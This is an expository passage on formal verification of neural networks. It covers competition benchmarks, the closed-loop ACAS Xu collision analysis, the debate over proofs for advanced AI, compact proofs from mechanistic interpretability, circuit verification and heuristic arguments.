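MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, has a physical version of this property. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor objects, and the label must stay the same when the camera moves or turns slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The designers calculate the minimum and maximum of each of the 5,376 pixel values during the movement, and let each value vary independently within its own limits. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six.

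The resulting box contains every image the movement can produce and many it can't. A proof therefore covers the whole movement, but a counterexample may not match any camera position. The movement is much smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving robot, so even 93 proofs are weak evidence that the networks would work on such a robot.

### Every state of a controller

For a controller, engineers often want a property that holds in every state the system can be in. Suppose x is a drone's distance in metres from its intended line, between −2 and 2. Once a second, a network measures x and moves the drone by

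f(x) = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x),

which equals −x/2, so the next position is x/2. The drone must never be more than 1 metre from the line. One can prove this with a safety certificate, a function V that marks a state as safe when V(x) ≤ 0. With V(x) = |x| − 1, two conditions have to hold for every x from −2 to 2:

- If V(x) ≤ 0, the drone is within 1 metre of the line.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x + f(x)) ≤ 0.

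Each condition concerns a single step, but together they imply that a drone that starts in a safe state stays within 1 metre at every later step, with no limit on the number of steps.

In practice V is usually another trained network. The competition's cersyve benchmark combines the certificate, the controller, the constraint and the equations of motion into one network, so that an ordinary verifier can check both conditions. Three tools settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The benchmark has a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task, which may explain the even split.

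A Lyapunov function establishes that the system also approaches its target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and must satisfy

V(x + f(x)) < V(x) for every other x in the region.

For the drone, V(x) = |x| works over the reals, because |x/2| is smaller than |x|. It fails in integer arithmetic that rounds down. At a measurement of −1, the network's output of 1/2 rounds to 0, so the drone stays where it is.

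The competition's Lyapunov benchmark concerns a simulated quadrotor. Each of its 80 specifications covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 and refuted 12. A refutation means that V is not a valid certificate in that ring, but the quadrotor may still be stable. To keep the problem simple, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply only to the approximation.

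For a given network, a larger region usually makes verification harder, because more ReLUs can switch between on and off. But these controllers have only two to six inputs and at most a few thousand parameters, so proofs over their whole state space can be easier than local proofs for an image classifier.

### Pairs of inputs

Some properties compare the network's outputs for two inputs. A network is monotonic in its first input if

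for every x and x′ in P with x₁ ≤ x′₁ and all other components equal, f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Databases can use networks to estimate how many rows a search will return. Widening the search should never lower the estimate, a property called monotonicity. A competition benchmark with such networks has 194 instances, some for monotonicity and others for the size of the error, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the property in all of them. Another benchmark tests ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for monotonicity, and all 50 of its properties turned out to be false. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so it is unclear whether anyone would want a collision-avoidance system to have these properties.

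A verifier can treat the two runs as one network with twice as many units. The worst-case complexity class stays the same, but if the original network has 300 ReLUs, the combined one has up to 2⁶⁰⁰ activation patterns. Bounds on each run alone are also of little use. For example, g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) rises from 0 to 1 and never falls as x goes from −1 to 1, but even the exact range of each run, [0, 1], implies only that g(x′) − g(x) lies between −1 and 1. To prove that the difference is never negative, the verifier must track the condition x ≤ x′ through every layer.

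Fairness is simpler when the sensitive feature has only two values, because the pair reduces to one input x and the difference f(x, 0) − f(x, 1). The earlier case of predicted maths scores, in which the two students differed only in gender, has this form. However, a network that ignores the sensitive feature always satisfies the property, even if it makes the same distinction through another feature, such as postcode.

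Robustness can also be global, applying to all pairs of inputs at once, but it then has to limit how much the scores change between nearby inputs. It cannot require any two inputs within ε to get the same class, because a classifier that uses at least two classes on a connected region must give different classes to some pair of inputs that close together.

### Pairs of networks

Two networks f and g are equivalent on P up to a tolerance δ if

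for every x in P, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ.

This isn't clearly harder than comparing two inputs. Both double the number of units, but here there is only one input, and if g is a slightly retrained version of f, the differences between corresponding units may stay small. The hardest case is δ = 0, because any looseness in the verifier's bounds prevents a proof.

The first version of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two models into one file to write a query about both. Roy and colleagues object that solvers then couldn't share bounds between copies of the same network, and that the merged file wasn't the one in use. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare several networks. It can mark two as "equal-to" each other, meaning they are the same file, or as "isomorphic-to", meaning they have the same structure but possibly different weights, for instance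 after retraining or quantisation.

The 2026 competition had a benchmark of this kind with ACAS Xu networks, and that benchmark also has no description yet. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the benchmark's 50 properties and refuted the other four, while PyRAT proved 40 and refuted none.

The new language still can't express some properties. Both sides of an inequality must have the same number type, so a user can compare a single-precision network with its 8-bit version only if the 8-bit model converts its outputs back to single precision. A query that uses the type "real" anywhere must use it everywhere, so a user can't state in one query that a network's deployed function stays within δ of its real-valued function. Every query also has the form "is there an input for which all these conditions hold?", so the language can't directly express properties such as "in every state, some action avoids a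 collision".

### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

Most work on the ACAS Xu networks verifies one advisory at a time, such as a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether following the advisories keeps the two aircraft apart. This is a closed-loop question, because each advisory changes the situation in which the system gives the next.

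The system issues an advisory every second: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Bak and Tran assumed favourable conditions, in which the other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the pilot follows every advisory immediately. They count it as a collision if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Every encounter starts beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, or about 18.5 kilometres.

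They divided the state space into cells, at first 500 feet wide, with steps of 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. They then modified the system to round its measurements to the nearest cell before running the network. All states in a cell now lead to the same advisory, so one run of the network is enough to find it. This works for networks of any size or type, and the advisories come from the deployed function. Only the inputs are rounded, and the network still computes in floating point, unlike the quantised networks of earlier sections.

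The search starts from the collisions and works backwards. For each cell that contains collisions, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps the cells in which the network would have given the advisory that led there. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it finds an encounter that began out of range. Bak and Tran replayed such encounters on the original system, without rounding. If the original avoided the collision, they made the cells smaller and searched again.

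| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Collisions in the original system, usually found within a minute |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | Collision in the original system, at an own speed of 964.1 |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Rounded system proved safe in about 32 minutes |
| 200 | 185 | Rounded system proved safe in about a minute |

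In one of the collisions, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Properties of single advisories don't rule out such failures, because they don't cover how the aircraft moves or what the network will advise next.

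A single collision is enough to show that the verified network properties don't guarantee safe flight, but not to estimate how common such failures are. The networks also belong to an early prototype.

The two safety proofs also cover only the system with rounded inputs, and they rule out collisions only at checks one second apart. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

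They also ran random simulations for comparison, in batches of 1.5 million encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. Across 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, no collision occurred with an own speed above 452.3 feet per second, although the backward search found one at 881.6.

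Most tools for controllers work forwards from the starting states, and their errors can build up from step to step. If the drone from the earlier example starts between −1 and 1, its correction lies between −½ and ½. A verifier that uses plain intervals ignores the correction's dependence on the position, so it computes that the next position lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its limits are about ±58, but the drone is within a millimetre of the line. Practical tools use representations that preserve more of the dependence. Even so, Bak and Tran write that forward methods had verified the ACAS Xu loop only for small sets of starting states.

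*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's competition for networks used as controllers, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) competed on 12 benchmarks. The competition for network-level properties had thirteen tools and twice as many benchmarks in its regular track, so closed-loop verification still seems a much smaller field.

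### Boxes of embeddings instead of sentences

For ACAS Xu, the network-level properties leave out what happens after the network gives its output. For safeNLP, they leave out what happens before it receives its input. The property that users care about is

for every sentence s that asks whether the user is talking to a machine, f(E(s)) = positive,

where E is the language model, f is the small classifier, and E(s) is a vector of 30 numbers called an embedding. (A second dataset has medical questions instead.) EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when asked, so a developer might well want a guarantee of this kind.

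Since this set of sentences has no mathematical definition, the designers replaced it with the boxes described earlier. Each box B is the smallest one that contains the embeddings of a known sentence's variants, which have changed characters, changed words or a new phrasing. The property is

for every v in B, f(v) = positive.

The box may miss some rewordings, and it is also too large. In 30 dimensions it has over a billion corners, most of which combine extreme values from several variants. Much of the box may therefore be far from the embedding of any sentence.

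All 1,080 specifications require the answer "positive". A classifier that gave this answer to every input would satisfy them all but be useless. An ordinary test on unrelated sentences would reveal the problem, so a developer needs the accuracy figures as well as the proofs.

### Properties that need a further model

The property "recognises pedestrians" has the form "for every image x that shows a pedestrian, f(x) = pedestrian", but nobody can write the condition on x as a formula. Albarghouthi points out that this is why people use deep learning for such tasks. Some partial properties avoid this problem by requiring only that the outputs be consistent. For example, if a network reports that A is on top of B and B is on top of C, it must not also report that C is on top of A. One can check this without knowing what is in the picture, but consistent outputs may still be incorrect.

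A second network can also define the images. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 instances and refuted 12. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the allowed range. They don't show that a real camera would record similar images, or that the vehicle in a generated image appears at the requested distance.

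"Does no harm" depends on what happens after the output. One could write it as

for every x in P and every outcome w in W(x, f(x)), w is not harmful,

but this requires a model W of the possible outcomes and a definition of harm. For ACAS Xu, W consisted of a few equations of motion, and harm meant coming within 500 feet. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, W would have to include what patients do with the advice and how their bodies respond.

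How often a network makes errors depends on how often each input occurs. The network g has a huge number of counterexamples in single precision, but a program whose inputs stay below 1000 never receives one. Collision estimates for ACAS Xu also vary. Bak and Tran simulated encounters at equal altitude, with all speeds and directions equally likely, and found about one collision in 88,000 encounters. They cite an earlier study, based on realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, that found about one in 10,000.

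Testing can provide a statistical guarantee when inputs can be sampled from the distribution the system will face in use. If 1.5 million independent samples produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that distribution is below about two in a million.

### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The ACAS Xu analysis has the same parts on a much smaller scale. The guarantee may also be a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

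Critics argue that nobody can make such world models accurate enough. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for deriving the effects of an AI system's actions. Even with such rules, a prover would need far more precise data about the present state of the world than anyone can collect. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that the necessary proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does.

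*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly anticipates this objection. A world model need not be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates. It should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. A model that allows outcomes that cannot happen can still support a valid proof, as the MetaRoom boxes do even though they contain impossible images.

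ACAS Xu shows the difficulty with this answer. Bak and Tran model an intruder that only flies straight. The collisions they found matter in practice because real intruders can also fly straight, but their safety proofs don't cover an intruder that turns. A more cautious model would allow the intruder any manoeuvre, but they point out that a faster intruder could then always force a collision, so no controller could be proved safe. A useful model has to allow some turns but not every manoeuvre, and whoever builds it has to justify what it excludes with evidence about how pilots fly. Researchers can draw on recorded encounters between aircraft for this. The critics' case is strongest where nobody has comparable data, as with the effects of a new molecule on the human body.

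Supporters reply that AI systems are rapidly getting better at proving theorems and translating informal statements into formal ones. They concede that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but expect much stronger tools to change this. Better provers would help find proofs and might help write specifications. They would not by themselves supply the missing measurements, so this reply does not answer the main objection.

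The two sides disagree less about ordinary software. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write formally verified programs, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. A compiler or an encryption routine has a precise definition of correct behaviour, as Turing's factorial routine did, and proving it correct doesn't require a model of biology.

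## Proofs that use a network's internal structure

Networks with different mechanisms can satisfy the same specification. For example, g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) and h(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) compute the same function over the reals, but g subtracts two numbers that grow with x, while h uses clipping. A proof about inputs and outputs therefore doesn't show which mechanism a network uses. Knowing the mechanism can still make the proof shorter. For g, it helps to notice that x cancels when x ≥ 0.

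Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out such mechanisms from a trained network's weights. Some use what they find to shorten proofs, and others use verifiers to check whether an interpretation is right.

### Many circuits for one function

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with six components that read two bits, x₁ and x₂. The output is the exclusive or (⊕) of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components are

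v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is x₂. A circuit is a subset of the components, proposed to explain the network's behaviour. v₁ alone computes x₂, and so do v₂ and v₄ together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Sixteen of the 64 subsets compute the network's function exactly, so agreement with the network on every input can't determine which of them is the mechanism.

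### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much a known mechanism shortens a proof. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has a single attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The theorems have a different form from most in this field, since they give a lower bound b on accuracy over all inputs:

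share of the 64⁴ sequences answered correctly ≥ b.

The researchers worked out the mechanism from one model and then confirmed it on the others. The attention head takes a weighted average over the four numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of 30. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

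The brute-force proof uses none of this structure and runs the model on each of the 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the sequence 5, 9, 60, 20 and compare the scores of the right answer, 60, and some wrong answer. Each number in the sequence counts for or against the wrong answer. If 9 favours it more than 5 does, then 9, 9, 60, 20 is at least as hard for the model as the original sequence. Otherwise, 5, 5, 60, 20 is. (This ignores the order of the numbers, for which the proof assumes the worst case.) So if the model answers both of these sequences correctly, it must also answer 5, 9, 60, 20 correctly.

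The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The resulting bound is looser, because the proof has to count a sequence as wrong whenever one of its simpler versions fails.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every model: brute force, the three-number proof and 100 variants of proofs that need even less computation. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

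| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two numbers at a time, attention scores never computed in full | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Like interval bounds, these proofs lose precision when they take the minimum of each part of a calculation separately, ignoring what the parts share. The averaging trick moves the average of one part into the other before taking minimums, which cancels most of what they share.

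The advantage over brute force grows with input length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The three-number proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

These proofs also differ in which function they cover. Brute force runs the program itself, so its result holds for the deployed function. The shorter proofs assume real-number arithmetic, but their bounds are calculated in floating point. Gross and colleagues leave this gap to future work.

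### How small errors add up

The proofs that need the least computation lose so much accuracy mainly because of errors that are tiny in practice. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, the product of four weight matrices. Nearly all of it follows one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can therefore compute the strongest patterns exactly and only bound the rest.

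In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. A score rises by about 7 when the number increases by 1, so an error of this size is harmless. However, finding the 1.85 requires multiplying the four matrices, which the proof is supposed to avoid. Bounding the remainder of each matrix separately by its spectral norm and multiplying the bounds gives a limit of about 43, which is too large for the proof to distinguish numbers less than about six apart. An estimate that takes less computation, based on the sum of the squared entries, gives 2,732, which is useless because the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

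The bounds grow because a proof must allow for the worst case, in which the errors in each matrix line up with those in the next and amplify them. The actual errors look like noise and mostly cancel, but the researchers found no way to prove this without a lot of computation. They suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem would get worse in deeper networks.

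Better interpretations led to better bounds. In one family of proofs that treat attention as a single pattern, the strength of that pattern in each model explained about 41% of the variation in the bounds. Gross and colleagues also report that shorter proofs leave fewer "unexplained dimensions". This is weaker evidence that understanding shortens proofs, because the measure counts what a proof still has to check by enumeration, and the amount of enumeration largely determines the proof's length.

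*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations. A tight bound indicates that an explanation is accurate, and a proof that needs little computation indicates that it is simple. The paper cites later work by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025) on the method. But a low grade doesn't show that an explanation is false. The explanation of the attention head above is essentially right, yet some proofs based on it guarantee an accuracy of only about 30%.

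### Using a verifier to check a circuit

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit on sample inputs. They keep the circuit C, fix the output of every other component at a constant such as zero, and compare the result with that of the full network G. Hadad and colleagues instead require agreement over a whole region Z:

for every z in Z, ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ.

This is the equivalence property from the previous section, with the circuit as the second network. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier α,β-CROWN proves that the property still holds.

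The experiments used image networks from the verification literature. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. For each dataset, Hadad and colleagues searched for 100 circuits and compared the results with those of the same search using sampled inputs.

| Dataset | Sampling: components | Sampling: robust over the region | Verified: components | Verified: seconds per circuit |
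|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

The verified circuits are all robust by construction, so their size is the more informative result. They have at most about three more components on average than the sampled circuits, most of which fail the robustness test. The search takes 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling takes less than a second. The guarantee depends on the verifier, which analyses the real-valued function and can have bugs.

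The choice of constants is somewhat arbitrary, since a component might never output zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, under which the circuit must match the network on a given input whenever the other components take the values they would have for some other input in Z. Circuits found with constant values met this condition in only 33% to 63% of cases. The verified search again produced circuits of similar size, but took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

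Even together, the two guarantees don't identify the mechanism. In the example with six components, all 16 circuits satisfy both, because the components left out always cancel one another. If the replacement values may come from several inputs at once, v₂ and v₃ no longer have to cancel, and only circuits that contain all of v₁ to v₅ pass. This stricter test finds every component that can affect the output, including those that have no net effect in normal use.

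### When is a circuit as small as possible?

Researchers generally consider smaller circuits easier to interpret, but removing components one at a time can stop at a circuit that could still be made smaller. In the same example, the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} computes x₂, and removing any single component breaks it. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which also computes x₂.

This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove this for the case where a circuit must satisfy both guarantees, the replacement values come from a region at least as large as Z, and any mixture of values from different inputs is allowed. The search then ends with a circuit that contains no smaller working circuit, though another circuit in the network may still be smaller.

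To find out whether a smaller circuit exists, Hadad and colleagues searched for groups of up to three components such that removing the whole group breaks every circuit. A working circuit must contain at least one member of each group. If the groups are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, for example, every working circuit has at least two components. In some runs, the circuit from the simple search had exactly the minimum size implied by the groups, which proves that no smaller one exists.

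Formal explanations apply the same idea to a network's inputs. A set of inputs is sufficient for a decision if fixing their values keeps the class the same however the other inputs change within the allowed region. The binarised neuron from an earlier section outputs +1 when at least four of its five inputs agree with their weights. If all five agree, any four of them form a smallest sufficient set. If exactly two disagree, those two are sufficient for the output of −1.

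A sufficient set of inputs stays sufficient when more inputs are fixed. Removing inputs one at a time, each only if the rest stay sufficient, therefore always ends with a set from which no input can be removed. This takes one verification query per input, or 784 for a handwritten digit. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder. Hadad and colleagues cite several studies that use neural network verifiers to certify input-based explanations.

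### Reading a program out of a network

If a network's internal values turn out to be discrete, one may be able to describe the whole mechanism as an ordinary program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks, which update a hidden state after each element of a sequence. Their method has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that answers a full batch of test examples correctly.
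2. Simplify the weights. Most of this step uses changes of coordinates that leave the network's function unchanged, but at the end the method rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Collect the hidden states for many inputs, group them into clusters, and give each cluster a label made of integers or bits.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the updates and outputs, and insert them into a Python program.

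For instance, the hidden states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, so the method replaces them with those four integers. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, which represent the current digit of the result and the carry. The extracted program uses the addition method taught in school, but in binary.

The method solved 32 of the 62 tasks that remained after the researchers discarded those on which training failed to produce an accurate network. Thirteen of the 32 involve only repeating or adding up recent numbers. Some failures occurred because noise blurred the clusters. In others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network used continuous values, so there were no discrete states to find.

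Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program gave the right answer on all the test data. This is not enough to transfer the program's properties to the network. Suppose a network is meant to determine whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. Its state h starts at 0, and each new bit x changes it to |h − x|. If training produces

new h = 1.005 · |h − x|

instead, the method rounds 1.005 to 1 and extracts a correct program. The network's state, rounded to the nearest whole number, agrees with the program on every sequence of 20 bits. But after a 1 followed by 81 zeros, the state is about 1.505, which rounds to 2.

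To exclude such cases, one can draw a region around each discrete state and prove that the network's initial state lies in the region for the program's initial state, that each possible input takes every point in a region to the region for the program's next state, and that every point in a region gives the program's output. As with the drone controller in the previous section, these conditions cover only one step but imply that the network and the program agree on sequences of any length. The network with 1.005 can't satisfy the second condition, because repeated zeros eventually push its state out of any bounded region.

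A network can satisfy the property if each step pulls the state back towards the centre of a region. If this leaves a margin large enough to absorb the rounding errors, the same proof also covers the deployed function.

Michaud and colleagues used Dafny to verify a translation of the program they extracted from their binary adder network, not the network itself. They write that the proof shows the program adds any binary numbers correctly, but the code fixes their length at 10 bits. There are only about a million pairs of 10-bit numbers, so running the network on all of them would show directly whether it adds them correctly.

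### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that knowing a network's mechanism can make a proof millions of times shorter, and that a program can sometimes replace a network's weights. They can't show that large models have mechanisms anyone could describe briefly. The researchers knew what to look for, and finding the largest number has a short solution that people already knew, while writing a good summary of a text may not have a short solution.

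The tests on longer sequences don't show whether the approach scales either, because they increased the number of possible inputs but not the depth of the model. Gross and colleagues studied transformers with one layer and none of the ReLU-like units that make up much of a typical language model. They call scaling an open question, and argue that it depends largely on whether interpretability itself scales.

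### Heuristic explanations

One response is to give up the requirement of proof. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has developed a theory of heuristic arguments, partly to reason about neural networks. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the common mathematical practice of treating two quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think they are related. For example, mathematicians have argued in this way that Fermat's last theorem should be true and that the unproved ABC conjecture is plausible.

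Typical-case estimates are most clearly appealing where small errors add up. If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1, a proof that uses no other information about them must allow for a total of magnitude 10,000. If the errors are independent and equally likely to have either sign, the magnitude of the total is typically around 100. Gross and colleagues suggest such estimates as a possible way around the errors that ruined their shortest proofs.

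A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best estimate of its value, which new arguments could change. For example, if x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1000, an estimator that treats the two hidden units of g as independent would estimate that g is below 1/2 for about half of all inputs. Adding the argument that both units contain the same x would lower this estimate to zero, which is correct over the reals.

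Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explores requirements for a good estimator, such as respecting proofs where they exist. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it could then correct them in advance. It also formulates a no-coincidence principle, which says that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. If this is true, even a network with no short safety proof would have a heuristic argument explaining its behaviour.

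One objection is that no such estimator exists yet. Christiano, Neyman and Xu leave finding one as an open problem, and they consider their proposal for a simple class of calculations inadequate. Without an estimator, it is hard to say what counts as an adequate explanation, so the no-coincidence principle is hard to test.

A second objection is that even a good heuristic estimator gives no guarantee, and overlooking a relationship can make a system look much safer than it is. If two filters each miss one harmful request in a thousand, the presumption of independence implies that one in a million gets past both, but the true figure is one in a thousand if both filters miss the same requests. An attacker could create such a relationship deliberately. For example, a heuristic estimator could miss the cancellation that Zombori and colleagues built into their digit classifier, unless someone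 supplied the argument that reveals it.
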